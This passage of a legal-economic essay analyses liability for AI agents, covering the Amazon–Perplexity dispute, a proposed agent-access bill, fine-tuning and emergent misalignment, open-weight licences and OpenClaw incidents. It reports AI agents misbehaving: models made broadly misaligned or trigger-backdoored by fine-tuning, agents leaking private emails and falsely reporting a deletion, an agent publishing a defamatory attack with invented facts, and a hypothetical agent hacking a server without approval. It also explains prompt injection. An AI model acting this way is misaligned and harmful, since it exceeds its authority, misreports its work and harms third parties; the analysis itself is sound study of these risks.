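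Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider the August ruling and called Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The court refused on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

Eleven days later Amazon filed an amended complaint in the lower court, accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals judges. Amazon had also just blocked Muse, an AI assistant from Meta. Constantin (2026) observes in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that both moves rely on contract law instead of hacking law. Smith had noted that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service.

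Those terms bind Amazon's customers. Amazon told people who used Muse that an unauthorised agent violated conditions "to which our customers have agreed". Users may therefore be breaching their contract because Meta's agent does not identify itself, which only Meta can change. Amazon could close these customers' accounts, but it would lose their business.

### Why a host may block safe agents

Amazon objects to Muse on both safety and business grounds. It says that the agent appears to capture customers' passwords, which Meta denies. A stolen password can hurt the customer. Amazon also says that agents bypass the personalised parts of its shopping pages, but this may mainly hurt Amazon itself.

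Suppose an agent saves a shopper the equivalent of $2 on each order. It also causes $0.50 in security costs for Amazon and reduces Amazon's advertising income by $3, which sellers save. Society gains $1.50 per order, but Amazon loses $3.50. A careless agent offers the same benefits but causes $5 in security costs, so society would be better off without it. Amazon has a reason to block both agents, so a shopper who sees only that an agent is blocked cannot tell whether it is dangerous.

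Amazon might also admit an agent of its own that causes security costs of 1, because that agent would keep showing the advertisements. Amazon would then have excluded the safest of the three agents. The outside provider cannot easily pay Amazon for access, because the shopper would pay at most 2 for the service and Amazon would want at least 3.50. Sellers would gain enough to make up the difference, but there are too many of them to negotiate a joint payment.

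If Amazon lost the right to refuse agents, it would have to admit the careless one too, which would cost society 3 per order.

Amazon's conduct is consistent with both motives. PPC Land reports that Amazon told AI bots from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta in August 2025 to stay out of its store. Amazon was also developing Rufus, a shopping chatbot, and testing "Buy For Me", a feature that buys products from other companies' websites. But in October its chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors that Amazon was in talks with outside agent companies. Amazon denies that lost advertising is its main concern.

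Amazon compares itself to a restaurant that can decide whether a delivery app may take orders for it. The comparison supports a right to know who is ordering. It gives weaker support for an unrestricted right to refuse, because a typical restaurant doesn't run a delivery app that competes with the one it turns away. Amazon's principle would also let other retailers refuse its own "Buy For Me" agent.

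### Certified delegation

In *Delegation Rights*, Zhang and Xu (2026) look for a rule that separates safe agents from unwelcome ones. They consider an account holder's right to let an automated proxy do what the holder may already do by hand. The proxy would act under the holder's identity, with no more authority than the holder has, and would lose access when the holder withdrew permission. This right is narrower than a right to collect data from a website or to enter it as an independent business.

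The model has a user, an agent provider and a host platform. Each first makes investments that are valuable mainly in this relationship. The user sets up tasks and learns to monitor the agent, the provider adapts the agent to the site and makes it more reliable, and the host improves its fraud detection and infrastructure. The three parties cannot write a contract that covers every future change, so they bargain over the gains after they have invested.

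If the host controls access, it can threaten to exclude an agent that the provider has already paid to build, which economists call hold-up. A provider that expects to give away much of its gain invests less, and so does the user. A protected right to delegate reduces hold-up, but it leaves the provider with too little reason to prevent harm to the host or strangers.

The model divides the gains by the Shapley value, which gives each party the average amount it adds across all the orders in which the parties could join. Suppose the three can gain 12 by cooperating (this example is not from the paper). If the host can exclude the agent, nobody gains anything until all three have joined. The last to join adds 12, and each is last in a third of the possible orders, so each gets 4.

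If the user has a protected right to delegate, the user and the provider might gain 6 without the host's cooperation. The host then adds 6 if it joins last and nothing otherwise, so it gets 2. The user and the provider share the other 10 equally.

| Who controls access | User | Agent provider | Host platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| User | 5 | 5 | 2 |

Suppose the provider can spend 1.20 on an improvement that raises the joint gain by 3. If the host controls access, the provider gets a third of the increase, or 1, and doesn't make the improvement. If the user controls access, and the user and provider can always obtain half the joint gain without the host, the provider gets 1.25 and makes the improvement. But user control weakens the host's incentive to make improvements of its own. If the host's better fraud detection raised the joint gain by 3, the host would get 1 under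 host control and only 0.50 under user control.

Neither arrangement gives the provider a reason to protect people outside the bargain. Suppose a safeguard would cost the provider 0.80 and prevent expected harm of 3 to those people. Under user control, the provider skips the safeguard and keeps its 5.

Under Zhang and Xu's proposal, certified delegation, an agent certified as safe gets the access it would have under user control, while an uncertified agent needs the host's consent. In the example, a provider gets 4.20 if it pays for the safeguard and 4 if it stays uncertified, so it buys the safeguard. If the safeguard cost 1.50, the provider would do better uncertified, even though the safeguard would still be worth more to society than it cost. Certification can motivate a provider to spend on safety only up to the value of the access it protects.

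Each party has obligations under the scheme. The provider must show that the user authorised the agent, keep auditable records, limit how often the agent contacts the site, collect no more data than the task needs and meet security standards. The provider has a reason to invest in these measures before launch because its access depends on them.

The host must not turn away a certified agent merely because it is automated, but may exclude one that fails the standard. It can no longer use a vague safety concern to demand a share of the provider's profits, and it gains more from investing in ways to recognise unsafe agents than in ways to block every agent. However, as the example shows, it may gain less from improving the service that all the agents use.

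The account holder has to authorise the agent explicitly, keep it within the account's own permissions and be able to revoke its access. Secure access gives the account holder more reason to write careful instructions and check the agent's purchases, because the host cannot suddenly make that effort useless. This care mainly protects the account holder, who has much less reason to watch for the agent overloading the store or exposing another customer's data.

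In Zhang and Xu's analysis, user control looks better where users and agent providers create most of the value, and host control looks better where the main danger is to privacy, identity systems or third parties. For instance, an agent that reads someone's messages on a social network also sees what their friends wrote, which the friends never agreed to share with it. In Zhang and Xu's simulations, certification wastes less value than full control by either side, but they chose the numbers to illustrate the mechanism, not to estimate the effects of a real dispute.

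The model compares rules about who controls access, but it does not yield a single rule for who should pay when a certified agent causes a loss. The choice of liability rule would change the incentives. If a certificate protected the provider from liability, the provider would have a reason to meet the standard but not to exceed it, as under a negligence rule. Strict liability would give the provider a reason to fix problems that the certifier had missed, provided it had enough money to pay for the losses.

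### The AI AGENT Act

Senator Mark Warner introduced a similar scheme in Congress on 21 July 2026, the Artificial Intelligence Access, Gatekeeper Exchange, and Nondiscriminatory Transfer Act (S. 5051). The bill concerns access to large platforms for consumers' agents, and it is before the Senate commerce committee. When he presented it, Warner cited that month's attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face.

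The bill would let a user appoint a "custodial user agent" to shop, post content or change account settings on the same terms as the user. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, covered platforms would have to maintain an interface for these agents on fair, reasonable and nondiscriminatory terms. Platforms could not favour their own agents and would have to give outside ones "functionally equivalent" access. They could impose security requirements and cut off malicious agents, but would have to report refusals of access to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which could review them.

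Agent providers would register with the FTC and accept duties that users could not waive. They would have to follow the user's instructions, protect the user's data, avoid self-dealing, keep auditable records and act as carefully as a prudent person would. They could not use this data for advertising. A provider certified by a recognised body would be presumed to have complied unless evidence showed otherwise.

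The Comet dispute could continue even if the bill passed. The bill is written for registered agents that connect through a separate channel, and it does not address agents that operate a user's browser and appear to the website as the user. Perplexity would probably have to build a different connection to get the bill's protection.

The best argument for the bill is that it denies a company the final say over an outside agent it competes with. Amazon could still exclude the careless agent in the earlier example, but it would have to justify excluding the safe one to a regulator that doesn't sell advertising. A registered provider would also have a reason to identify its agent, because doing so would secure access instead of getting the agent blocked. Without the bill's duties to the user, though, a shopper might escape Amazon's sponsored results only to get an agent that favours whichever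 sellers pay its provider.

However, the bill would require hosts to open new access points to software that can misread instructions and that outsiders can manipulate. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in a web page or message, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. A seller could use this to make an agent buy something or disclose private information. One flaw in a popular certified agent could expose many accounts at once, and a certificate based on last month's tests may be weak evidence of an agent's safety if its provider has since updated the model.

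The bill also doesn't settle who pays when an authenticated agent does something its user did not authorise. Davis Wright Tremaine gives the example of a request to "book a good hotel in New York" that results in a far more expensive booking than the traveller expected. The traveller, the hotel, the host platform or the agent provider could have to cover the loss. A host can limit its losses by refusing risky agents, but the bill would reduce its power to refuse them and give it no clear right to recover losses caused by a certified agent it admits.

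That gap is a better reason to amend the bill than to reject it. Congress could make providers liable for losses their agents cause to hosts and other outsiders, and require them to have insurance before they register so that small providers could pay. Hosts would then have less reason to fear safe agents, though Amazon would still lose the advertising income. The harder problem is that the FTC and the certifiers may not be able to judge an agent's safety quickly enough. Amazon says it faced a new version of Comet within a day of blocking it, but the courts took about nine months after Amazon sued to grant an injunction and overturn it.

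## Models changed by fine-tuning or released with open weights

Perplexity could release a new version of Comet within a day because it controlled its own product. A firm can also change a model it did not make. Fine-tuning adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds. The fine-tuner chose the examples used in fine-tuning and the model provider chose the earlier training, so neither chose everything that shaped the finished model. The provider keeps much more control if the tuned model stays on its computers than if the fine-tuner can download the weights.

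### Fine-tuning on the provider's computers

OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* describes the usual procedure, in which the customer collects example prompts with the answers it wants, uploads them, chooses a base model, starts the training and tests the result. The fine-tuner behind the booking agent might upload several thousand old questions about fare rules with correct answers. After training, it sends requests to the tuned model over the internet and never receives the weights.

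The provider can step in at several points. Microsoft screens the training data and stops the job if it finds content above a set level of harmfulness. It then tests the trained model for harmful responses before the customer can deploy it. OpenAI's *Safety checks* states that the company checks all fine-tuned models, and OpenAI can cut off a whole organisation for repeated violations.

An honest fine-tuner may learn little from these checks. In *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected*, a customer on OpenAI's forum describes a training file that the company blocked as unsafe, although its public moderation tool had flagged none of the examples. A vague rejection makes the filter harder to get around, but it also doesn't tell the customer what to fix.

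OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service. According to an email that a customer posted in *OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning availability*, active customers can start new training jobs until 6 January 2027, and their tuned models will run until OpenAI retires the underlying model. A fine-tuner that doesn't want to depend on such decisions can use an open-weight model.

### Fine-tuning downloaded weights

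Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that a developer loses control of a model's weights once it publishes them. If the developer later finds a flaw, it can publish a corrected version but can't make anybody install it. The fine-tuner can inspect the weights, save copies at every stage of training and keep its fine-tuning data private, but it usually lacks the original training data and the developer's internal test records.

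| | Provider's fine-tuning service | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|
| Screening the new training data | Provider and fine-tuner | Fine-tuner |
| Testing the tuned model | Provider and fine-tuner | Fine-tuner |
| Monitoring its use | Provider | Whoever runs the model |
| Suspending a user | Provider | Whoever runs the model for others |
| Recalling a faulty model | Provider can retire it for everyone | Developer can offer a new version, but old copies remain |
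| What the fine-tuner can see | Its own data, the model's answers and some test scores | Its own data, the weights and every intermediate version |

Many businesses rent computers from a cloud company to run an open-weight model. The cloud company may be able to monitor or suspend the agent, even though it did not help train the model. Lior told Axios that the leading AI developers are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, but that companies that host or deploy a model may deserve a share when their choices contribute to harm.

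### Narrow training with broad effects

Training a model on one narrow task can change how it behaves on unrelated subjects. Betley, Warncke and colleagues call this emergent misalignment in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026). They first reported it in February 2025 and published further experiments in *Nature* in January 2026.

Researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 artificial coding tasks. In each task, a user asked for help and received code with an undisclosed security flaw. As expected, the tuned model then wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time. The researchers also asked it open-ended questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and had GPT-4o score the answers for harmfulness. The tuned model gave misaligned answers 20 per cent of the time, and the original model never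 did. One answer suggested that a user who was fed up with their husband hire a hitman. The rate of misaligned answers was about 50 per cent for the newer GPT-4.1, while weaker models showed almost no effect.

Models trained on secure code or trained to comply with harmful requests did not change in this way. The effect also did not appear when the user in the training examples had asked for the same insecure code, for instance to teach a class. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the model responds to the intentions the examples imply as well as to the code.

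A fine-tuner's routine tests could miss the problem. The insecure-code models typically still refused openly harmful requests, so a check on refusals would not reveal it. Betley and colleagues also produced models that misbehaved only when the user's message contained a particular trigger. Misaligned answers became more common when the model had to reply in a format that resembled its training data, such as Python code, and some models that had seemed unaffected in conversation gave misaligned answers only in that format. This matters for agents because they do much of their work in code.

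### Replications and explanations

Other teams have produced the effect by fine-tuning models on bad medical, risky financial or dangerous extreme-sports advice, at rates of up to 40 per cent. It is less clear how many models are vulnerable. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found consistent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters, but *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the effect as robust across model families and sizes. The two findings are easier to reconcile if many models show the effect in some training runs but few show it in every run.

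*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduced the effect but found it highly sensitive to small features of the training data. A few good examples seemed to realign a misaligned model almost immediately, but much of that recovery depended on differences in answer length. When the researchers removed those differences, they could repeatedly make the models misaligned and then aligned again.

Researchers also disagree about whether stopping training early is a good remedy. Betley and colleagues trained versions of a Qwen model from Alibaba on secure and insecure code and tested them every ten steps. The versions began to diverge in their attitudes after about 40 steps, while their coding was still improving, so the team doubted that early stopping would be enough. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* found that in most cases a model mastered its task before it became misaligned, and that stopping in time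 preserved more than 90 per cent of task performance.

Even if early stopping works, someone has to test the intermediate versions of the model. A fine-tuner with downloaded weights can do this, but a customer of a hosted service can do it only if the provider makes those versions available, as *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* urges. Training with smaller adjustments at each step doesn't require access to those versions, and it removed about three-quarters of the misalignment while preserving nearly all the task performance.

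One explanation is that a model learns many characters in its original training, some of them malicious, and that narrow training on bad examples brings out a malicious one. Betley and colleagues cite work in which training on insecure code strengthened a "toxic persona" feature inside a model. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) also favours this explanation. It cites a study in which three methods that developers use to reduce misalignment all lowered the rate but left some misaligned behaviour that appeared only in particular contexts, including harmless ones. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) notes that separately tuned models develop similar internal patterns, but that this doesn't establish that the same components cause the behaviour in each.

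### Blame for an effect that nobody foresaw

Suppose in 2024 the booking agent's fine-tuner had used old sales transcripts in which staff recommended worthless travel insurance, and the agent later gave a traveller dangerous medical advice. The fine-tuner might have expected bad advice about insurance but not about medicine, and the provider might never have seen the transcripts. A court applying a negligence rule would ask what a reasonable firm could have foreseen, and might find neither firm liable. Strict liability would compensate the traveller. It could have made both firms more cautious about fine-tuning in general, but it could not have made them guard specifically against a danger neither had imagined.

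The general danger has been public since February 2025, so a firm can no longer easily call it unforeseeable. But nobody can reliably predict which training data will cause it. In *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, a study by outside experts for the European Commission, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) write that they know of no method for bounding in advance how much a given amount of fine-tuning will change a model's behaviour, and that they doubt one will appear soon. The sensible precaution is therefore to test the model after tuning it.

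A provider with many customers can test fine-tuned models cheaply. If a good test costs 100,000 to develop and 50 to run, a provider with 2,000 fine-tuners pays 100 per model, while a fine-tuner that developed its own would pay 100,050. This makes the provider of a hosted service the cheapest cost avoider for problems that a general test can find. The developer of an open-weight model can't test every copy, but it can publish the test, which would leave fine-tuners little excuse for not running it.

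A court should not assume that every careless fine-tuner creates a dangerous model. Betley and colleagues acknowledge that their questions may not predict harm in practice, and most of the training sets in this research were at least partly artificial. One team found that at least 75 per cent of the code examples had to be insecure before the effect appeared. A company that trains a model on its own code, with an occasional flaw, would be far below that level.

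### When a fine-tuner becomes a provider

The EU's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose models but doesn't specify when a fine-tuner becomes one. In its July guidelines, the European Commission (2025) treats a fine-tuner as the provider of the modified model only if the fine-tuning significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (large-scale risk from the most capable models). As an indication, the Commission looks at whether the fine-tuning used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

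A common estimate is that training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token of text. Training a model with 32 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens would therefore take about 1.9 × 10²⁴ operations, and the threshold for becoming a provider is a third of that, 6.4 × 10²³. Fine-tuning the model on 6,000 examples, the number used in the insecure-code experiment, would take about 5.8 × 10¹⁷ operations if each example were 500 tokens long. This is roughly a millionth of the threshold, so a fine-tuner would need more than 6 billion such examples to become a provider.

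If the fine-tuner doesn't know how much computing the original model took and can't estimate it, the Commission sets the threshold at a third of 10²³ operations, or a third of 10²⁵ for a model with systemic risk. In the example, the threshold would be about 19 times lower. A company planning a very large modification therefore has a reason to ask for the original model's figure, but ordinary fine-tuning uses far less computing than either threshold.

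Above the threshold, the fine-tuner has to document its changes, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the data it added. It doesn't have to document the original training. If the original model carries systemic risk, the fine-tuner must also notify the Commission, and assess and reduce the risks of the modified model.

The European Commission explains that it uses a fraction instead of a fixed number because training a larger model on the same data takes more computing power, so a fixed number would treat equivalent changes to large and small models differently. The Commission expects few fine-tuners to reach the threshold for now. Its *General FAQ* adds that the high threshold protects developers who build on existing models. The FAQ also says that the guidelines are not binding and apply only to the AI Act.

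A fine-tuner below the threshold can therefore still be sued, and European product liability law has its own test for substantial modification. The fine-tuner may also have duties under the AI Act for the finished system it sells. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) reports that the duties for high-risk uses such as recruitment will apply from December 2027, while the Commission has been able to fine model providers since August 2026.

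Part of the Commission's justification is that an original provider can't reasonably foresee how a modification above the threshold will change the model's systemic risk. Emergent misalignment suggests that the provider may not foresee the effects of much smaller modifications either. The computing power used for a modification is probably a better indicator of whether the model has gained new abilities than of whether it has become more prone to cause harm.

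Pacchiardi and colleagues consider measuring the change in behaviour directly. One method scores the original and tuned models on several abilities and adds up the differences. If the tuned model scores 8 instead of 7 on one ability and the same on the rest, the total difference is 1. But a model that kept the same abilities and began giving harmful advice would show no difference. The researchers suggest also measuring what models tend to do, but leave the details to later work. Such tests cost more than counting operations, and a fine-tuner would learn only after training whether it had become a provider.

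### An open-weight licence

The Qwen model that Betley and colleagues tested during training comes from Alibaba, which released it under the Apache License 2.0, a standard software licence that many open-weight developers use. The licence gives users a perpetual and irrevocable copyright licence. Under Section 7, users receive the work "as is", with no warranty that it is fit for a particular purpose, and they must decide for themselves whether it is appropriate and accept the risks.

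Section 8 excludes the developer's liability to the user for damages, even if the developer was negligent. The developer is liable only where the law requires it, as it may for deliberate or grossly negligent acts, or where the developer has agreed to it in writing. If a business's tuned agent destroys the business's records, the business would therefore probably recover nothing from the developer. The providers' contracts for hosted models would have led to a similar result, because they cap liability at the past year's fees, which are zero for a free model.

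Section 9 allows a company that redistributes the model to charge for a warranty or an indemnity. The company must do so on its own behalf and protect the original developer from any resulting claims. A specialist could therefore tune and test a free model, sell it to travel agencies with a warranty and charge more for risky uses.

The licence protects the developer less against claims by third parties, who never accepted it. Unlike OpenAI's 2025 agreement, it contains no general promise by users to reimburse the developer for such claims. If courts allow them, a developer that gives its model away may have nobody to recover the cost from.

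### The developer's responsibility after release

The main argument for making the developer pay is that release is its last chance to act. Only the developer could choose the original training data, build safeguards into the model and study how the model responds to fine-tuning before publishing it. A fine-tuner that later causes harm may also be anonymous or unable to pay damages. If the developer owes nothing in these cases, it has less reason to be careful before release, the only time when its care can protect everyone.

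But the developer usually earns nothing directly from a download and can't charge risky users more. Some companies gain indirectly, such as Nvidia, which sells the chips that many open models run on. In summer 2026 it signed a letter in favour of open weights, along with Microsoft and more than 250 other organisations. According to *Supporting Openness & Safety* (Slater, 2026), the signatories argue that these models widen access, strengthen competition and give users more control. The developer receives only a small part of those benefits, so full liability could deter it from releasing a useful model.

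Suppose releasing a model would bring total benefits of 10 million, including 0.5 million for its developer, but altered copies would cause expected harm of 2 million to strangers. A safeguard that costs 0.3 million would halve that harm. With no liability, the developer releases the model without the safeguard, and society gains 8 million. If the developer is strictly liable for all the harm, release would cost it 1.3 million even with the safeguard, so it does not release the model, and society gains nothing. Under a negligence rule, it adds the safeguard and releases the model, and society gains 8.7 million.

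Negligence works badly for a less useful model. If the total benefits were only 1.2 million, the safeguard and the remaining harm would cost more than the model was worth. The developer would still release it, because it would keep 0.2 million after paying for the safeguard. This is the activity-level problem from Shavell's model, and it is worse here because the developer can't reverse the release.

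The example also assumes that the safeguard survives fine-tuning. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* cites earlier findings that fine-tuning can make models less likely to refuse harmful requests. If downstream users can easily undo a safeguard, a court applying the Hand formula should give the developer less credit for adding it. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data or not publishing the weights might be more effective.

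Slater argues that open developers should be regulated, but that their duties should reflect what they know and control. California took this approach when it revised a law that requires operating systems to collect users' ages. The revised bill does not treat distributors as operating-system providers if their licences let others copy, redistribute and modify the software. Companies that run centralised account systems must still comply.

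For AI models, a similar rule could make the developer responsible for testing before release and for warning users about flaws it finds later. The fine-tuner would be responsible for its data and for testing the result, and a cloud company would be responsible for acting on dangerous use it can see. This would give each of them a reason to take the precautions it can. But if a person with no money ran an altered model on a home computer and it harmed someone, the rule would not compensate the victim unless the developer had also been careless or the law made the developer pay even if it had not been.

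## OpenClaw and personal agents run by individuals

OpenClaw is a free program that lets anyone run an AI agent on a home computer. It connects a language model to the user's email, calendar, files and chat apps, and keeps the agent running day and night. Peter Steinberger wrote it in Austria as a weekend project. By mid-2026, according to OpenClaw, people were starting 4.5 million new agents a week.

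### Who supplies the parts

Steinberger joined OpenAI in February 2026, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said at the time that OpenClaw would move to a foundation with OpenAI's support (Mijares Torres, 2026, *OpenAI hires OpenClaw AI agent developer Peter Steinberg*). The foundation is now an American non-profit with paid staff, and Steinberger still makes the technical decisions. The foundation publishes OpenClaw under the MIT licence, which lets anyone copy and change the program.

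OpenClaw doesn't include a model. Users can pay a provider for one or run an open-weight model on their own machine, and they choose whether to give the agent full access to the computer or confine it to a closed-off part, according to TechSpot. Volunteers and companies write add-ons called skills and share them on a site called ClawHub.

| Party | What it supplies | What it gains | What it can change |
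|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw's foundation | The program and security advice | Donations, including from OpenAI | Default settings and new versions |
| Model provider | The language model | Usage fees, or nothing if the user downloaded the weights | Training and safeguards; a paying customer's access |
| Skill authors | Add-ons | Varies; many share their work | Their own code |
| User | Tasks, accounts and a computer | The agent's work | Model, permissions, instructions, supervision, the off switch |

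In the booking-agent example, a software firm set the agent's permissions. Here the user sets them, and is also the decider, the deployer and the main beneficiary. The foundation presents this as the attraction: "Your agent, your machine, your rules." Such a user resembles the self-employed courier, whom a court can influence just by making the courier pay for accidents. But that works only if victims can find the user and the user can pay.

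The foundation also leaves much of the security to the user. In its guidance, the foundation assumes that each installation is controlled by one person or by a team whose members trust each other. It warns that the program does not protect users of the same agent from one another if they are hostile. The project also classes reports that someone manipulated an agent through its prompts as "not vulnerabilities by design", and takes no action on them unless the attack also got past a policy, a login or a sandbox. This is understandable, since the foundation can't retrain the model, but it means that protection against such manipulation depends on the model provider's training and on how much access the user has granted.

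### Agents that obeyed the wrong people

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when people other than the owner talk to such an agent. They set up six OpenClaw agents on separate virtual machines, four running on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, and two on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agents had email accounts, took part in group chats and could run any command on their machines. Over two weeks, twenty AI researchers tried to make the agents fail.

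One researcher told an agent called Ash a fictional password, asked it to keep the password secret from its owner, and then asked it to delete the email containing the password. Ash had no tool for deleting a single email, so it offered to reset the whole account. After the researcher approved twice, Ash wiped its own email setup, which the owner had to reinstall by hand. Ash reported that it had deleted the email, but the email was still in the online mailbox.

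The agents also gave away information. Ash sent a list of 124 emails to a researcher who wasn't its owner, though most were unrelated to that person, and later sent the full text of nine. Another agent, Jarvis, managed a fictional owner's mailbox, where the team had planted a social security number, bank details and medical information. Jarvis refused to give out the social security number by itself, but disclosed all the planted information when it forwarded the emails.

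The owner has a good reason to prevent the first kind of accident, because the owner loses the mailbox. The owner has less reason to prevent the accident involving the emails, because some of their contents concerned the people who had written to the owner. Those people had not chosen OpenClaw and could not change its settings.

The study shows that these failures can happen, but Shapira and colleagues did not try to estimate how often. Twenty experts trying to break six agents will find more faults than ordinary users would. The software was new and buggy, and people prompted most of the agents' actions. The agents did refuse some requests, such as one to help fake the sender of an email.

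The researchers had also left the agents' tools unrestricted and let outsiders talk to them, which goes against the foundation's current guidance. That is only a partial excuse, because any agent that reads its owner's email receives messages from strangers.

These agents rarely acted alone, contrary to the popular picture of them. They usually asked a human for detailed instructions, even when their owner had told them to work independently.

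### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

In the same month, an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun seemed to act much more independently. It submitted a small change to speed up matplotlib, a free Python library for drawing charts, and Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected it. Shambaugh explains in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the project required a human to be involved in new contributions, and that he had set this task aside for beginners who wanted to learn. The maintainers later concluded that the change wasn't worth making.

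The agent responded by publishing a 1,100-word post on its own blog that attacked Shambaugh by name, and it linked to the post from the code discussion. The post contained invented facts and, according to PC Gamer, presented the rejection as a form of oppression. About a quarter of the online comments that Shambaugh saw took the agent's side, generally where people had followed a link to the agent's post rather than his. The news site Ars Technica then covered the story, but had to withdraw its article because it attributed quotations to Shambaugh that an AI had made up. The agent later posted an apology but left the attack online.

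Nobody knew whose agent it was. Shambaugh used public records from GitHub, the website where the project keeps its code, to show that the agent had worked for 59 hours without a break and published the attack eight hours into that stretch. This suggested that a machine was doing the work, but the records did not identify its owner. Shambaugh publicly asked the operator to come forward, anonymously if they preferred.

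The operator eventually came forward anonymously. According to the operator's statement, which Shambaugh published, the agent was a "social experiment" to see whether an AI could contribute to scientific software. It ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts so that it could not leak the operator's personal data, but this isolation did not protect the people the agent dealt with. The operator also switched between models from several providers, so no single company could see everything the agent did, which made it harder for any of them to notice a problem.

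The operator said they sent messages of five to ten words and usually told the agent to answer comments without asking. They denied ordering the attack or reading it in advance, though the denial's wording leaves unclear whether they had told the agent how to reply. When the agent reported the complaints, the operator told it to "act more professional", and left it running for six days after the attack.

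OpenClaw stores an agent's character in SOUL.md, a file in ordinary English that the agent can edit. MJ Rathbun's file described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included an instruction not to back down. But it also included instructions not to leak private information or be unpleasant to people, and it did not mention revenge. The operator claimed not to know when some of the more combative lines had appeared.

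Shambaugh estimates a 75 per cent chance that the agent wrote the attack without direction, a 20 per cent chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5 per cent chance that a human was posing as an AI. The agents in Shapira and colleagues' study were timid, which is a reason to be slightly more doubtful that this one acted without direction. But this operator had told the agent to schedule its own work and stop asking questions.

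Whether the operator ordered the attack may matter less for liability than it seems. An operator who ordered it used the agent as a tool, while one who didn't still learned of it and could have deleted the post or switched off the agent with almost no effort. Under the Hand formula, failing to act during those six days is much harder to defend than the original instructions.

A victim would first have to find the operator. GitHub, the model providers and any company that rented out the virtual machine might each have some of the identifying information, and getting it could take several court orders. Shambaugh found some clues to the operator's identity but kept them private to avoid a witch hunt.

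### Who was negligent when the agent broke in?

*Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a paper from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes a hypothetical case involving another kind of harm. IMDA brought together more than 20 people from Singapore's legal community to discuss the subject. The paper came out in May, three months before Axios reported the similar incident at an Australian fitness class.

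In the hypothetical, Alice uses a personal assistant sold by company Y. She keeps her personal and credit card details in a document with a cloud provider, Z. She sets a payment limit and tells the agent to ask her before doing anything sensitive or high-impact. One night she asks it to sign her up for a popular class that opens at midnight. Z's service is down for maintenance, so the agent breaks into Z's servers to get the document. This causes Z more downtime and exposes the files of other customers, some of whom become victims of identity theft. The agent's written reasoning shows that it classed the break-in as a high-impact action but went ahead because Alice was asleep and the class might fill up.

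To win a negligence claim, Z and its customers must show that a defendant owed them a duty of care, fell short of it and caused a kind of loss that a reasonable person could have foreseen. IMDA's group considered each party in turn.

**The model developer** could have trained the model to follow instructions like Alice's and refuse illegal actions, and could have told its customers how often the model failed to do so. The safeguards failed to prevent the break-in, but no known safeguard is perfect. The claim against the developer would be stronger if it had found in its own tests that the model skipped requests for approval and had not disclosed this.

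**The tooling provider** supplied the software that turns the model's choices into clicks in a browser. The software worked as intended, so the provider is probably not liable unless the agent used a website that the software should have blocked.

**Company Y** put the parts together, and should have tested the result and given users a way to supervise it. A model may not follow an instruction in its prompt, but Y could have built in a step that stopped the agent until Alice approved. Y's terms hold the user responsible and warn that the agent may act unexpectedly. IMDA's group thought that such a disclaimer might limit Y's duty of care, but that would be hard on Z, which never agreed to it. The bigger obstacle to finding a duty is that Y had no close relationship with Z or its customers. A court might refuse to recognise a duty that Y would then owe to everyone.

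Alice would have to meet the standard of a reasonable non-technical user. She had set a spending limit and told the agent to ask first. Watching it constantly would have prevented the break-in, but it would have left her little reason to have an agent book the class.

**Z** is mainly a claimant. If its security had been below the industry standard, a court could have reduced its compensation, and its customers might have sued it. IMDA's group left open whether businesses should now take special precautions against agents. The customers controlled only where they stored their files.

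Even a careless defendant could argue that nobody would expect a booking assistant to hack a server. One answer is that the law requires only the type of harm to be foreseeable, not the way it came about. IMDA gives the example of a company whose trading agent steals from other people's accounts. The company could foresee financial losses from bad trades, so its failure to foresee theft may not matter. That argument is weaker for Alice's agent, because it's not obvious that leaked files are a natural risk of booking classes. Some members of the group replied that everyone knows agents are unpredictable, but that reasoning would make every harm an agent could cause foreseeable.

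The group accepted that all of these parties might have taken reasonable care, in which case Z and its customers would bear the loss. So it also discussed strict liability, perhaps with one company paying the victims and then recovering shares from the others. Some members objected that this would treat careful and careless firms alike. In Shavell's model, however, careful firms pay less because they have fewer accidents. The members' worry about unlimited losses is more serious, and the group considered capping damages or applying the rule only to high-risk uses.

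If Alice had used OpenClaw, there would have been no company Y. She would have chosen the model and the permissions herself, and a court might expect more of somebody who gives a free program full access to a computer than of somebody who buys a finished product. Z could sue only Alice, a foundation that charged her nothing, and the model provider, if she used one.

### When the user's liability is enough

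In *Manufacturer Liability for Harms Caused by Consumers to Others* (2005), the economists Hay and Spier asked when a product's maker should pay for harm that its customers do to other people. Their examples include guns, cars and a lawnmower that throws a stone into a neighbour's eye.

In the model, a manufacturer spends x on the safety of each product and the user spends y on being careful. The probability of an accident, p(x, y), falls as either one spends more, and an accident costs a stranger d. The best choices for society minimise x + y + p(x, y)d.

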